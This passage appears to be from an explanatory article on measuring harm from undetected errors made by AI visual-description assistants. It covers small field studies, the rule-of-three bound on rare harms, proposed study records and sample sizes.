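Suppose one assistant gets 90 of 100 answers right and its users notice 8 of the 10 errors. Another gets 94 right, but its users notice only 1 of the 6 errors. The second assistant is more accurate, but its users miss five errors instead of two. Counting unnoticed errors is also not enough, because five wrong shirt colors matter much less than one wrong dose.

Accuracy also doesn't measure the user's time. A correct price counts the same whether the user got it after one question or ten. The time available also affects how many errors people catch. Chen and colleagues allowed four minutes per image, but someone at a bus stop may have only a few seconds.

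Most field studies have between 10 and 30 participants, many of them experienced users. All 15 people in the study by Chen and colleagues had used AI description tools before. Those with more experience knew more of the common errors, so newcomers would probably catch fewer.

Small studies are also unlikely to detect rare but serious harm. If a study records no serious harm, there is a simple estimate of how high the true rate could still be, with 95 percent confidence:

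highest plausible rate = 3 ÷ number of answers

The two-week diary study of GPT-4o covered 626 follow-up questions. If none of the answers had caused serious harm, the true rate could have been as high as 3 ÷ 626, or about one in 200. At that rate, someone who asks five questions a day would have about nine serious incidents a year. The real rate is probably far lower, but the study is too small to establish that.

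### Records that would measure harm

To measure harm from undetected errors, researchers would need to check every answer, including those the user was happy with, and know what the user did next.

| What to record | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Question and answer | "How long do I microwave this?" "Four minutes." |
| User's confidence and action | Fairly sure; heated the meal for four minutes |
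| Correct answer, from a sighted checker | Seven minutes |
| Whether and how the user noticed | Found the middle cold but blamed the microwave |
| Consequence | Threw away half the meal |
| Time spent | Two photos and three minutes |
| Likely alternative without the assistant | Would have called a neighbor |

Users should report how confident they are in the assistant's answer before they learn the correct one, because people easily convince themselves afterward that they had doubts. Researchers should ask about consequences again a few weeks later, since users discover some errors only when they open a can or receive a bill. Researchers also need to record what help users would otherwise have relied on, because other sources of help, such as a neighbor reading a label, can be wrong too.

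A researcher who checks the answers and finds that an assistant has told someone the wrong dose is ethically obliged to warn them immediately, which prevents the harm the study is trying to measure. For medicines, it would be safer to use empty packages and ask participants what they would take.

The study would also have to be large. If one answer in 10,000 led to a serious injury, researchers would need about 30,000 answers for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one injury. If people used the assistant as often as those in the diary study did, that would take about 1,000 people two weeks. Unnoticed errors about doses and cooking times are probably much more common than injuries, so a smaller study could count those instead.
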